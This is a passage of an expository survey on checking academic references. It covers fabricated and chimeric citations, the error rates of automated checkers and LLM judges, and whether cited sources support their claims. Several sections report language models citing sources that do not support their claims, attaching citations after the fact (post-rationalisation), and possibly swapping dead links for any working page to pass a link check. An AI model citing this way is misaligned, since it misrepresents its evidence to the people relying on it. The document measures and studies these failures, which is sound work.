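İlter's confidence interval for the 0.14% rate is 0.08% to 0.25%, but the formula assumes that fabrications occur independently, and 11 of the 13 were in two papers. No second person checked the verdicts. For 280 of the 326, İlter did no separate search and relied on the record the program had found and on knowledge of the literature. The program also accepted some references without comparing authors. Still, none of these weaknesses could plausibly bring the rate back to near 17%.

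### What title matching misses

Comparing titles cannot catch references that attach false details to a real title, as more than half of the hallucinated references in *Testing Our Foundations* did. It also doesn't work when the citation style omits titles, as in some physics journals. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers such fields poorly.

Some checkers add authors and year to the score. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* uses a scale from 0 to 100, with 60% of the score based on the title, 20% on the authors and 20% on the year. A false reference with a real title, the right year and entirely invented authors would score 80 on this scale. The damaged AugMix reference is real and has the right authors and year, but its title similarity is only 0.58, so it would score about 75, lower than the false reference. Comparing each field separately avoids this problem because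 the checker can then report which field is wrong.

Comparing authors also has limits, as İlter's second audit shows. Nine of the 13 fabricated references were chimeric, including one built around a real method called ContrastiveMix. The program had a category for similar titles with different authors, which should have caught these. Only two of the nine were in it:

- Five had titles so altered that the search did not find the real paper, so the program had no author list to compare.
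- Two counted as title variants, a category for references whose authors seemed to agree with the record.
- Two reached the category for different authors, along with 65 other references, of which only two were fabricated.

A chimeric reference can score between 50% and 85% against the real paper, the same range as an ordinary mistake like the AugMix title, so the score alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

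Author comparison produces many false alarms too. In *Testing Our Foundations*, the program flagged 1,278 references whose authors did not fit the ACM record with the matching title. In 450 cases, the program had matched the wrong work, such as an ACM paper with a title similar to that of a cited blog post. The researchers classified the other 828 by hand:

| Reason for the mismatch | Number |
|---|---|
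| ACM's data differed from the correct reference printed in the paper | 229 |
| Authors missing, added, reordered or possibly invented | 225 |
| Acceptable variation in a real reference | 188 |
| Committee and working group reports, which people cite in many ways | 150 |
| Typing errors and unusual forms of "et al." | 36 |

In the largest group, the error was in the database. For example, ACM's data listed the name "Chesñevar" as "Ches nevar". In the second group, missing authors were by far the most common problem. One reference to a brain imaging study of programmers listed only four of the study's six authors, an omission a person could easily make.

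### Real works that searches don't find

Databases mainly cover journal articles, conference papers and preprints. Theses, workshop papers and technical reports are often missing, which is one reason İlter had to judge so many references by hand. Old books may have no DOI and no online copy. Google Scholar covers more than most, but according to its *Search Help*, it may omit short items such as book reviews, editorials and letters, and usually omits documents without a title or author.

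Title matching can miss a work that is in the database if the reference gives its title in translation. Einstein's 1905 paper on special relativity is *Zur Elektrodynamik bewegter Körper*, but many people cite it as *On the Electrodynamics of Moving Bodies*. Comparing the German and English titles character by character gives a low similarity score.

Searches can also miss renamed preprints. In İlter's audit, four references to renamed arXiv papers also gave the wrong identifier, so neither the current title nor the identifier led to the cited work.

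Software can also damage a reference. Data School's *How we investigated ghost references in academic articles* (2026) describes references in which the authors, journal, volume and pages were all correct but the title was very different. The team first recorded these as uncertain. After contacting some of the researchers, it learned that the causes included errors in reference management software, so it left such cases out of its count. İlter found a *Nature* feature by Stokel-Walker and Van Noorden under the name "Jo, A." A program had probably taken the start of the surname of the feature's illustrator, Pawel Jońca, from the page and listed it as the author.

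A failed search isn't enough to show that a work doesn't exist. A 2022 security paper cited *Heimdallr: Scalable enclaves for modular applications* as a paper from OSDI 2021, a computer systems conference. Xu and colleagues checked the complete proceedings and found no such paper. This is strong evidence because the proceedings would include any paper from the conference. The citing paper appeared before ChatGPT was released, so the false reference was probably a person's mistake.

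### Entries that exist only as citations

A hit in Google Scholar does not prove that a paper exists. Google Scholar extracts the reference lists of the papers it indexes, and when it can't find a cited work online, it may create an entry from the references alone. It marks these entries "[citation]". They have a citation count but no abstract and usually no link. Tay suspects that a reference must appear in several papers before it gets an entry, though Google has not confirmed this.

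Many of these entries are for real works. Tay's own blog posts have entries because academic papers have cited them. Citation indexes can also hold stray entries for works they already list. *Google Scholar: Stray citations* describes more than 100 such records in the Web of Science, a commercial index, all for the two editions of Geert Hofstede's *Culture's Consequences*.

But the same process also creates entries for fabricated references. Ben Williamson, an education researcher at the University of Edinburgh, found the nonexistent paper *Education governance and datafication* cited in a manuscript submitted to a journal that Williamson edits. Glasswings' *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (2026) reproduces Williamson's account of looking for it online. The first result, the version with Piattoeva as co-author, had the same title but different authors and a different journal,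 with a volume and page numbers. Conflicting details like these are a warning sign, since a published article normally has one journal and one page range.

Each new citation of a nonexistent paper makes it easier to find and so more likely to convince the next author. In *When Citations Lead Nowhere*, Han, Manoharan and colleagues examined more than 3,200 papers, mostly on AI in education, and found at least one unverifiable reference in 69 of them (2.16%). They warn that such references can become visible in academic search systems once other papers repeat them. Zhao and colleagues found that references to nonexistent publications that have Google Scholar entries have increased steeply since 2024 in all four archives they studied.

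These entries can also spread. Tay describes how library software can turn a false reference into what looks like a catalogue record, with a button to request a copy. Corrections are slow because Google Scholar typically takes six to nine months or longer to update an existing record.

To avoid the problem, a checker can untick "include citations" in Google Scholar's sidebar and accept only results that lead to the work itself or to a publisher's or library's record of it. OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar don't appear to create entries from unmatched references. But any index can link a false reference to a real paper if its matching is too loose. The computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac learned of the garbled reference in a dental journal from a Google Scholar notification that listed it as a new citation of Cabanac's work. Naddaf and Quill report that the reference's title resembled that of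 a preprint Cabanac had posted in 2021.

### From outcome to next step

A checker's report is more useful if it separates these cases. *RefVerifier* (2026), a manuscript-checking tool, uses three labels: "validated", "unvalidatable" for items such as unpublished manuscripts, and "suspicious" for contradictions such as a real title with the wrong authors. Whoever handles the flagged references needs finer distinctions, because a faulty DOI and a search that returns nothing call for different actions.

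| Outcome | What the checker found | Next action |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | The title and all authors match a record | Check whether the work supports the sentence |
| Details differ | The title matches, but the authors, venue or year do not | Compare the reference with the paper itself, since the record may be wrong |
| Partial match | The closest title is similar but not the same | Open that paper and look for earlier versions, then compare the authors |
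| Identifier mismatch | The DOI or arXiv number belongs to another work | Search for the title, and correct the identifier if the work exists |
| Non-academic source | The reference is to a web page, report, dataset or software | Look on the issuing organisation's site or in a web archive |
| Citation-only entry | The work appears only in other papers' reference lists | Treat it as not found |
| Not found | Every search answered, and none returned a similar title | Reread the original entry, try the original language and library catalogues, and check the contents of the named issue or proceedings |
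| Not checked | The program could not read the reference, or a search failed | Repair the text or repeat the search, and draw no conclusion until then |
| Fabricated | A person has found that the work is not where the reference places it, or anywhere else | Ask the author for a copy, and remove the reference if there is none |

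## How reliable automated checkers are

Several free programs run the whole procedure, from reading a PDF to searching the databases, and flag the references they cannot confirm. Judging such a checker requires both its detection rate, or recall (the share of bad references it flags), and its false-alarm rate (the share of good references it flags by mistake). Some developers measure only the detection rate. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes a checker that flagged 94 of 100 fabricated citations from NeurIPS 2025 papers, but the test included no real references, so a program that flagged everything would have scored 100.

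### Five tools on the same 104 references

Badalova and Mayr tested five tools on the references of three scholarly documents. They had checked all 104 references by hand and found problems in 33, including wrong titles, mismatched authors or venues, faulty DOIs and works they could not verify.

| Tool | Bad references flagged | Bad references missed | Good references accepted | Good references flagged | Share of flags that were right |
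|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 2 | 37 | 34 | 48% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 15 | 51 | 20 | 47% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 4 | 43 | 28 | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 9 | 18 | 53 | 31% |
| RefChecker | 32 | 1 | 35 | 36 | 47% |

RefChecker caught all but one of the bad references, but it also flagged 36 of the 71 good ones. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms but missed almost half of the problems. It searches only local copies of arXiv, DBLP and the ACL Anthology, an archive of language processing papers.

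HalRef flagged 73% of the bad references and 75% of the good ones, so its flags did not help distinguish the two in this test. Flagging all 104 references would have been correct 32% of the time, slightly more often than HalRef's flags were. HalRef is designed for PDFs in the ACL conference layout, which may explain part of its result.

### What a flag is worth when fabrications are rare

Almost a third of the references in this test were bad, far more than in published papers. To see what the same error rates would mean elsewhere, let $d$ be the detection rate, $f$ the false-alarm rate and $p$ the base rate. Then

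$$\text{share of flags that are right}=\frac{d\,p}{d\,p+f\,(1-p)}$$

Suppose an editor runs RefChecker on 10,000 published references, of which 50 (0.5%) are fabricated. At the rates in the table, it would flag about 48 of the fabricated references (32/33) and about 5,045 of the 9,950 real ones (36/71). Only 48 of the 5,093 flags, or fewer than one in a hundred, would be correct. For the other four tools, between 0.5% and 1.1% of flags would be correct.

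With the same detection rate but only 1% false alarms, a checker would flag about 100 real references, and a third of its flags would be right. The detection rate matters much less. If this checker caught only 70% of the fabrications, 26% of its flags would still be right.

| Source of the references | Base rate | Flags right at RefChecker's rates in this test | Flags right with 1% false alarms |
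|---|---|---|---|
| Published papers in most fields | 0.3% | 0.6% | 23% |
| The example above | 0.5% | 1.0% | 33% |
| Working papers in social science and law | 2% | 3.8% | 66% |
| Unscreened submissions | 3% | 5.6% | 75% |
| A list that a model wrote from memory | 30% | 45% | 98% |

The same tool can therefore be nearly useless for auditing a journal but quite useful to an author checking references from a chatbot.

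These figures count a flag as correct only if the reference is fabricated. The 33 bad references in the test also included real works with wrong details, which are more common than fabricated references. A flag will therefore lead to something worth correcting more often than the table suggests.

The same arithmetic applies to real audits. In İlter's second audit, only 4% of the references that needed a human verdict were fabricated. Maxim Topaz said in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* (林, 2026) that false alarms were the hardest technical problem in the *Lancet* audit. A 1% false-alarm rate would have produced about 970,000 of them, roughly 240 for every fabrication the audit found. The team therefore added language-model screening and human validation to its filters.

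### Why the test may overstate false alarms

The false-alarm rates come from only 71 good references. With so small a sample, RefChecker's true rate could be anywhere from about 39% to 62%, and that range is valid only if the errors were independent. They may not have been, because 39 of the 71 references came from one document, and a single fault in reading it could have caused many of the false alarms.

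The tools' results also depend on how they received the references. Badalova and Mayr list practical problems such as faulty PDF extraction, sensitivity to BibTeX formatting, limits on database access and extra components that the user has to configure. Someone with a clean BibTeX file and the right access keys would avoid some of these.

The result also depends on which messages count as flags. RefChecker reports ordinary errors and warnings separately from likely fabrications. A sample report in Russinovich's *RefChecker* marks a reference as an error because it names "Minh-Thang Luong" where the database has "Thang Luong". Badalova and Mayr advise a manual check of any reference that a tool labels "not found", "mismatch" or "warning", so their counts may include messages like this one.

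RefChecker's own audit supports this reading. When Russinovich and colleagues ran it on accepted conference papers, usually fewer than 1% of references failed, so fewer than 1% can have been false alarms. The two results are compatible only if they count different messages or the tool ran under very different conditions. Xu and colleagues' title check also did much better than the five tools, rejecting only 0.4% of references in published papers, although it doesn't check authors.

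Both of these audits covered computer science and security conferences, and the databases include almost all of those conferences' papers. Rates near 1% are therefore possible in good conditions, but they may not hold in history or law. Even in machine learning, the ICLR conference reported a "significant false positive rate" for its 2026 screening system. For example, the system flagged a real paper because the authors had translated its title into English.

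### How RefChecker handles a doubtful reference

RefChecker spends most of its effort on the few references that a database search cannot settle. It first looks for each reference in Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex, Crossref, DBLP and the ACL Anthology. According to Russinovich, fixed rules then send a reference to a second stage in any of these cases:

- None of the five databases has it.
- It lists three or more authors, and fewer than 60% of them match any known paper.
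- Its DOI or arXiv number belongs to another paper.
- Its web address is broken or leads to another paper.

A year that is off by one or a variation in the venue's name is not enough.

In the second stage, a language model must search the web for a page devoted to the cited work. A mention in another paper's reference list does not count, which guards against entries that exist only as citations. The model returns the best link it found, the title, authors and year on that page, and a verdict of likely, unlikely or uncertain fabrication.

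If the model classifies the work as probably real, RefChecker compares the reference with the details the model found. It clears the earlier error only if the two agree in substance. That error may have come from matching the reference to the wrong edition or a similarly titled work.

In one of the documentation's samples, RefChecker could not verify "Llama guard (M. A. Research, 2024)", the kind of reference that needs this second stage. Llama Guard is a real safety model from Meta, and "M. A. Research" is probably "Meta AI Research" shortened as if it were a person's name.

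Russinovich and colleagues put the cost of one scan of a whole venue at about $0.04 per paper. Most of that probably pays for the language model. Database searches can hardly account for much of it, because 40 title searches at OpenAlex's price would use up the whole $0.04. A large scan can avoid that charge by searching local copies, which RefChecker supports. The figure can't include anyone's time to review the flags, since $0.04 pays for about five seconds of work at $30 an hour.

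For a single paper, checking time may matter more than price. RefChecker takes 1 to 2 seconds per reference with a Semantic Scholar API key and 5 to 10 seconds without one, so 40 references take about a minute with a key and three to seven minutes without one.

### Asking a language model for a verdict

Many authors will ask a chatbot whether a reference is real. Xu and colleagues tested this with 13 models and 100 references from their audit of published papers, half of them valid. Each model judged one reference at a time, with web search and step-by-step reasoning turned on. On average, the models were right 38% of the time. ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, did best with 56%, but it did so by rejecting almost every reference, including 44 of the 50 valid ones. GPT-5 scored 36% and Claude 4 scored 27%.

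Guessing alone can't explain these scores, because it would be right about half the time. The test may have counted unusable replies as wrong. Some of the invalid references were real papers with distorted titles, so the models may also have matched them to the originals and accepted them. The models searched through OpenRouter, the third-party service that makes the team's other result on search hard to interpret. The experiment is a good reason not to trust a bare verdict, but it does not show how well a model with a reliable search tool can judge references.

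Kim and colleagues got much better results with newer models, even without search. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 90.6% of the false references in their collection and 15.4% of the true ones. False-alarm rates across the 12 models ranged from 5.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which missed more than half of the false references, to 70.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

A model without search can only compare a reference with what it learned in training, so it tends to flag papers missing from its training text. GPT-5.1 flagged 41.1% of true references to papers from 2021 to 2023 and 75.9% to papers from 2024 and 2025. Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 did not get worse on the newer papers. They may be better at assessing references, or their training text may have included those papers.

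The results are also unstable. Rewording the prompt changed a model's false-alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. Opus 4.7's rate rose from 7.2% in May to 15.4% when the team repeated the test in September 2026. A journal therefore can't assume that a hosted model will give the same results months after testing, even if its name hasn't changed.

### From constructed errors to real ones

Most tests use false references that researchers made by altering real ones, but a checker that does well on these can still do badly on ordinary reference lists. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested the same systems on a generated set and a real-world set. The generated set has 3,586 real references and 2,500 altered or invented ones. The real-world set has 2,889 correct references and 467 that were already wrong when the team collected them from papers and online records.

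| System | Detection rate, generated | Detection rate, real-world | False alarms, generated | False alarms, real-world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 78% | 0% | 48% |
| GPTZero | 72% | 72% | 17% | 47% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 75% | 14% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 75% | 94% | 26% |
| CiteAudit | 97% | 95% | 4% | 5% |

GPT-5.2 accepted every real reference in the generated set but rejected almost half of those in the real-world set, so its accuracy fell from 96.5% to 55.9%. One likely reason is that the real references in the generated set came from official BibTeX entries, while references in papers have abbreviations and missing fields. Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, rejected nearly every reference in the generated set and was more accurate on the real-world set.

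Shi and colleagues' generated references are a poor guide to how often a checker wrongly flags correct references, which is the error that matters most when fabrications are rare. The researchers argue that their generated errors resemble real ones because GPTZero detected the same share of both, but its false alarms on correct references nearly tripled between the real and generated sets.

The team's own system did only slightly worse on real-world references than on the generated set. Its F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are right, also fell from 0.959 to 0.838, but mostly because only 14% of the real-world set is false, compared with 41% of the generated set. If the real-world set had the same share of false references as the generated set, and the system's error rates on it stayed the same, the score would be about 0.94. The system's developers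 also designed the test, so an outside comparison could be less favourable.

There is little evidence on models from autumn 2026. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) reports a pilot with Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini Flash 3.5 on 100 references from student dissertations, 20 of which the researchers had falsified. Gemini caught nine of the ten invented references and missed one whose title closely resembled a real publication's. Ten cases are too few to estimate a detection rate, and this result doesn't measure false alarms.

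Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* finds that models are getting better at checking citations with search tools but still make too many errors for court use. Their lack of access to legal sources also limits what they can check.

### What the more accurate designs have in common

The more accurate systems do not ask a model whether a reference is real. They first retrieve the closest record and then compare the reference with it. Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *CiteCheck*, keep these two jobs separate:

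1. A program searches Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex in turn, then the web, until it finds a sufficiently similar title.
2. A language model compares the reference with that record and scores the match from 0 to 10.
3. Fixed thresholds turn the score into a label. At 7.25 or above the reference is "exact", below 1.25 it is a "major" hallucination, and anything between is a "minor" one, meaning a real paper with wrong details.
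4. If an identifier led to a real paper with a different title, a second model call reviews the case.

In the team's test, CiteCheck correctly labelled 88.9% of 792 physics references. The best ordinary chatbot setup, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with web search and 27 worked examples, scored 83.2%. Without worked examples, web search raised Sonnet's accuracy from 70.1% to 81.6% and that of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 55.6% to 78.7%.

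CiteCheck was nearly perfect on invented papers, and most of its errors came from confusing exact references with slightly wrong ones. A single older model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote all the false references, and 85% of the original references led to arXiv. The system may therefore do worse on naturally occurring errors or in fields with poorer databases.

Searching databases can make a checker worse if it treats every failed search as evidence of fabrication. Kim and colleagues looked up the same references in Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv and applied different rules to the results. Flagging a reference when any of the three lacked the title gave a false-alarm rate of 72.9%. Flagging it only when all three lacked the title cut that rate to 4.9%, but detection fell from 83.5% to 25.1% because many of the false references had real titles with wrong details.

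The remedy is to flag a reference when no database has it or when a record contradicts it, for example by listing different authors. The team's program, bibtex-updater, works this way and sends undecided cases to a person or a language model. The table compares it with models working alone. The last column applies the formula above with a base rate of 0.5%.

| Checker | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Flags right |
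|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 from memory | 83.7% | 41.1% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.1 with up to five database lookups | 96.7% | 47.8% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 from memory | 90.6% | 15.4% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro from memory | 47.6% | 5.0% | 4.6% |
| bibtex-updater | 82.0% | 5.1% | 7.5% |
| bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 on undecided cases | 99.0% | 3.7% | 12% |

In the last design, bibtex-updater settled 882 of the 1,119 references by itself and passed on the other 237. When Sonnet 4.6 instead handled every reference, with the option to call bibtex-updater, it detected just as many false references but wrongly flagged 43.1% of the true ones. So the order of the steps mattered far more than the choice of model or database.

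Kim and colleagues developed bibtex-updater alongside the test collection, so they treat the tool's results as an upper bound. Even at that level of performance, only about one in eight of its flags on published references would be correct.

A language model can also leave a reference undecided, as İlter's program does with its "not checked" result. Naboulsi had a model judge each reference separately, using at most three searches. The model could answer "fabricated" only with positive evidence, such as an identifier that belongs to another work. If the searches failed or were inconclusive, it had to answer "unverifiable". This rule reduces false alarms but leaves more references for a person to resolve.

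### Letting a model correct its own links

A checker can also run during writing, before anyone sees the reference. Rao and colleagues gave three models 435 of the ExpertQA questions along with urlhealth, the link checker from their audit. The models could test the links they had cited, replace bad ones and test again. Rao and colleagues then compared the results with the models' earlier answers to the same questions, using urlhealth's labels for both.

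| Model | Non-resolving links without the tool | Non-resolving links with the tool | Links with unknown status, with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% |

The gain is large, but it depends on the model acting on the tool's results. In a preliminary run with the small model GPT-5-nano, 7.5% of the links in the final answers were still not live. The model called the tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had already rejected, sometimes for as many as 14 rounds.

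Between a tenth and a fifth of the links remained "unknown", so the low final rates do not mean that over 99% of the links work. When the team re-tested such links from the earlier audit in a browser, 11% were dead. If the same share applied here, about 2% of GPT-5.1's links would be dead but unrecognised, more than the 0.6% in the table.

Some of the improvement may also come from citing less, since a model can reduce its share of dead links by dropping doubtful sources as well as by finding better ones. GPT-5.1 averaged 46.4 links per question in the main audit and 11.1 in this experiment, though the comparison is rough because the main audit covered five times as many questions.

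The experiment also used the same test to guide the models and to score them. Since urlhealth accepts any 200 response, a model could replace a dead link with a soft 404 or an unrelated page and still improve its score. Rao and colleagues did not check whether the titles and authors in the answers were correct, or whether the replacement pages supported the claims they were cited for. A model that searches for any working link on a topic could make unsupported citations more common, because it may attach a real source to a sentence it wrote before finding that source.

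## Checking that a real paper supports the sentence that cites it

An existence check confirms only that a cited paper is real, so it cannot detect a citation that doesn't support its sentence. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) describes an AI agent that put a vaccine's efficacy against symptomatic COVID-19 at about 91% and cited a PubMed number. That PubMed number belongs to a real eye study that never mentions a vaccine. The efficacy figure was roughly right, and the agent named the correct trial. A checker with only the PubMed number would find a valid record and have no title to compare it with.

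Many unsupported citations are harder to notice because the cited paper is on the right topic but supports only a weaker claim than the one in the sentence.

### One sentence and its source

*BibAgent* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that detects unsupported citations. Its introduction cites three works for the claim that "misquotation rates of 10%–25% have been documented across disciplines", including *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015). The title, authors, year and journal given for that article are all correct, so the reference passes an existence check.

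Jergas and Baethge report in their abstract that they combined 28 studies and estimated that 25.4% of quotations were wrong. In this research, a quotation is any statement that an author attributes to a source, with or without quotation marks. The estimate supports the upper figure in the sentence. But all 28 studies concern medicine, so the paper cannot support "across disciplines" and, on its own, only partly supports the sentence.

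The sentence may still be true. The second cited work is also about medical journals, so a checker would have to open the third to see whether it covers other fields. If it does not, the authors could write "in medicine" instead or add a broader source.

### From the sentence to a verdict

A support check has four steps: isolate the claim, obtain the source's text, find the relevant passage and judge how well it supports the claim.

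Isolating the claim means deciding exactly what the source has to show. *SemanticCite* (Haan, 2025) describes a program of the same name that turns "Smith et al. (2020) found that exercise reduces cardiovascular risk by 30%" into "Exercise reduces cardiovascular risk by 30%". The shorter claim is easier to search for, but it leaves out that Smith's team made the finding. If Smith's paper only repeats someone else's result, the program may miss that.

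It can also be unclear whether a citation at the end of a paragraph covers the whole paragraph or only the last sentence. Several references may support a sentence together although none does so alone, so the annotator instructions in *MedCite* (2025) require a judgement on the whole set and another on each reference. Claims that something has not happened are harder still to check, because there may be no paper reporting that it hasn't. *GANDR* (2026), a study of legal answers, lists such claims as an unsolved case.

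The next obstacle is access, because a paywall or a blocked request may leave the checker with only the abstract. Haan considers this the main limit on SemanticCite's accuracy. Abstracts rarely include the experimental conditions, the limits of the sample or the authors' caveats. A checker can use an abstract to confirm a claim that appears in it, but can seldom use one to reject a claim about a detail. The detail may be in the body of the paper, so the right result is "not checked".

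Li and colleagues' system, BibAgent, tries to get around paywalls by reading later papers that cite the inaccessible one. It groups their descriptions of the source into short statements and compares each statement with the claim. The score is

$$V=\sum_j v_j\,\gamma_j$$

Here $v_j$ is 1 if statement $j$ supports the claim, −1 if it contradicts it and 0 otherwise. The weight $\gamma_j$ is larger when more influential papers make the statement, and the weights add up to 1. If a supporting statement has weight 0.6, a neutral one 0.3 and a contradicting one 0.1, the score is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. BibAgent accepts the citation if the score is above 0.3 and rejects it if the score is below −0.3. It gives no verdict for scores in between or when fewer than six later papers are available.

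This method tests whether a claim fits what other authors say about the source. Those authors may have copied the same mistake from each other, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method can reproduce a shared misconception.

Even with the full text, the checker has to find the right passage. SemanticCite cuts the paper into pieces of 512 characters, retrieves 15 that resemble the claim in meaning and 15 that share its words, and passes the best three to a language model. If the decisive caveat is in another piece, the model doesn't receive it. A verdict of "no support" is the hardest to establish, because it means that no passage in the paper supports the claim.

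For the judgement itself, *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023) gives a simple test, which is to put "according to the citation" in front of the sentence and consider whether the result is accurate. Its judges also had to copy out the fewest sentences that justified a verdict of full or partial support. This makes a judgement easy for someone else to review. Haan adds a fourth verdict for unclear cases and illustrates all four:

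| Verdict | Citing sentence | What the source reports | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full support | The human genome has approximately 20,000 protein-coding genes | About 20,000 | None |
| Partial support | Exercise guarantees a 50% reduction in cardiovascular disease risk | Up to 50% in some studies, with varying results | Add the qualification |
| No support | Drinking coffee cures cancer | Some compounds may lower the risk of certain cancers | Remove the claim or find another source |
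| Uncertain | Vitamin D prevents all cases of osteoporosis | Effectiveness varies with age, dose and initial deficiency | Reread the source and revise |

Even these examples are open to dispute. A source that reports varying effectiveness contradicts "prevents all cases", so "no support" seems a better label for the vitamin D sentence.

A source can support the claim and still be a poor choice because it has been retracted, is out of date or is too weak for the purpose. *When fluency outpaces provenance* treats whether a source is suitable as a separate question from whether it supports the claim.

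### How often people misquote their sources

Since the 1980s, researchers have measured how often medical papers misrepresent the sources they cite. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies covering 32,074 quotations, most of them in journal articles, and estimated that 16.9% were wrong. About half of these were major errors, in which the source does not support the claim at all. In one early example, the sources cited for a strong claim about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome never mentioned the condition. Minor errors include a reference to "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

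The quotations date from 1984 to 2022, so language models can have caused few of the errors. The error rate did not change over that period. The new estimate is lower than the 2015 estimate of 25.4% because Baethge and Jergas changed the calculation. Some studies had reported only how many references they checked. Dividing the errors by that number made the rate too high, because authors often quote a reference more than once. The same correction lowers the 2015 estimate to 17.0%.

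The correction may go too far. The rate was 21.5% in studies that counted quotations directly and 12.7% in those that needed the correction. The studies also differ so much that the rate in a new one could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 46%.

At the average rates, a medical paper with 40 references contains about 62 quotations, of which about ten are wrong, five of them seriously. At a fabrication rate of 0.3%, eight such papers together contain about one fabricated reference. Unsupported citations were therefore a much larger problem than fabricated ones long before authors used language models, at least in medicine.

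### How often models do

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, used a program called SourceCheckup to test answers to medical questions. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) reports their finding that between 50% and 90% of responses from seven models were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. The rate for whole responses is higher because a response fails if even one statement is unsupported. If each statement independently has a 30% chance of being unsupported, only about 17% of five-statement answers will be fully supported.

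Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, gave 14 models 130 research questions and had a language model judge each cited claim. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the linked pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims, depending on the model. Nearly all of GPT-5.4's links worked, but its sources supported 47.7% of its claims.

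When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The team attributes the drop to models mixing up facts when they combine many sources. The scoring may also contribute, because it applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it. A report with longer passages between citations would therefore score worse, even if its author meant each citation to cover one sentence.

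Jeong reports better results for biomedical agents, which produced 4,863 citations. Only 0.7% had identifiers that did not resolve. One model judge rated 15.9% of the rest as not supporting the claim, and another rated 10.6% that way. Both judges had only titles and abstracts, so they may have rejected claims that the full papers support. Even at the lower figure, unsupported citations were about 15 times as common as identifiers that did not resolve.

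These rates do not show whether models misquote more often than people. The medical studies used human judges and covered published papers, whose authors and reviewers had had a chance to correct errors. The model studies used model judges and covered unedited output, and they predate the models of autumn 2026.

Part of the problem arises when a system combines notes from several sources. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined research systems in which several models pass notes to each other. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the component that copies extracts from single documents made mistakes in 3.8% of sampled sentences, compared with 62.0% for the component that summarises all the documents from a search. The model that writes the final report introduced 84.7% of the report's errors, and about two-thirds of those it introduced were missing or incomplete citations rather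 than invented content. Telling this model to avoid uncited material and giving it the original extracts instead of notes raised the share of supported claims by about five percentage points.

### Citations added after the fact

A model can also write a claim from memory and then attach a document that resembles it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls this post-rationalisation, and distinguishes correct citations, where the document supports the claim, from faithful ones, where the model used the document to write the claim. A post-rationalised citation may be correct by luck, because the model remembered the fact accurately and found a suitable page. If the model misremembered a detail, the page will be on the right topic but won't contain the claim.

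Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested for this with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They gave it five passages and asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model answered that Heath Ledger does and cited the passage about him. They then added four words from that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to a passage summarizing the plot of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon passage instead, although the Ledger passage was still there.

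The citation moved in 9% to 15% of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 2.9% on a set based on web pages. Three versions of the model that other teams had trained to search, with rewards for correct answers, did no better, as expected, since the reward did not depend on the citation.

The experiment shows that a few matching words can determine which document a model cites. It does not show that one citation in seven is unfaithful in normal use, as Khan and Bhuyan suggest, because ordinary passages contain no planted words. The model was also much smaller than those in commercial products. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* mentions separate evidence from van Dort and Heuss, who examined a model's internal workings and found that it can cite a passage for a statement it did not draw from that passage.

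A support check cannot detect when a model cites a paper that supports its sentence but did not use that paper to write it. This hardly matters to a reader who wants evidence for the claim, but it matters more to an author who takes the citation as a sign that the model read the paper, and so trusts the rest of the model's summary of it.

### What automated support checkers achieve

BibAgent has some of the highest published scores. With GPT-5 as its underlying model, it succeeded on 98.8% of test items when it had the full text and 80.3% when it had to rely on later papers. GPT-5 without BibAgent's procedure scored 92.1% with the full text and 36.2% when it had to search the web for a paywalled source.

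The scoring was generous, though, because an item counted as correct if any one of three attempts gave the right verdict with a correct explanation. A score of 80.3% on that basis could reflect a success rate as low as 42% for a single attempt. A language model also wrote the test items. All of them were miscitations, so the scores don't measure how often correct citations would be wrongly flagged. The paywall test also left out the subtler errors.

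*ScientistCrew* (2026) tested its checker on correct citations as well as ones that the team had redirected to a wrong paper. In all three runs, the checker flagged every redirected citation and none of the correct ones. One of the redirected citations was in a sentence about robust loss functions, a way of training models on mislabelled data, and pointed to a paper on a different method called loss correction. The result is promising, but a wrong paper is easier to detect than a slight exaggeration of the right paper's findings.

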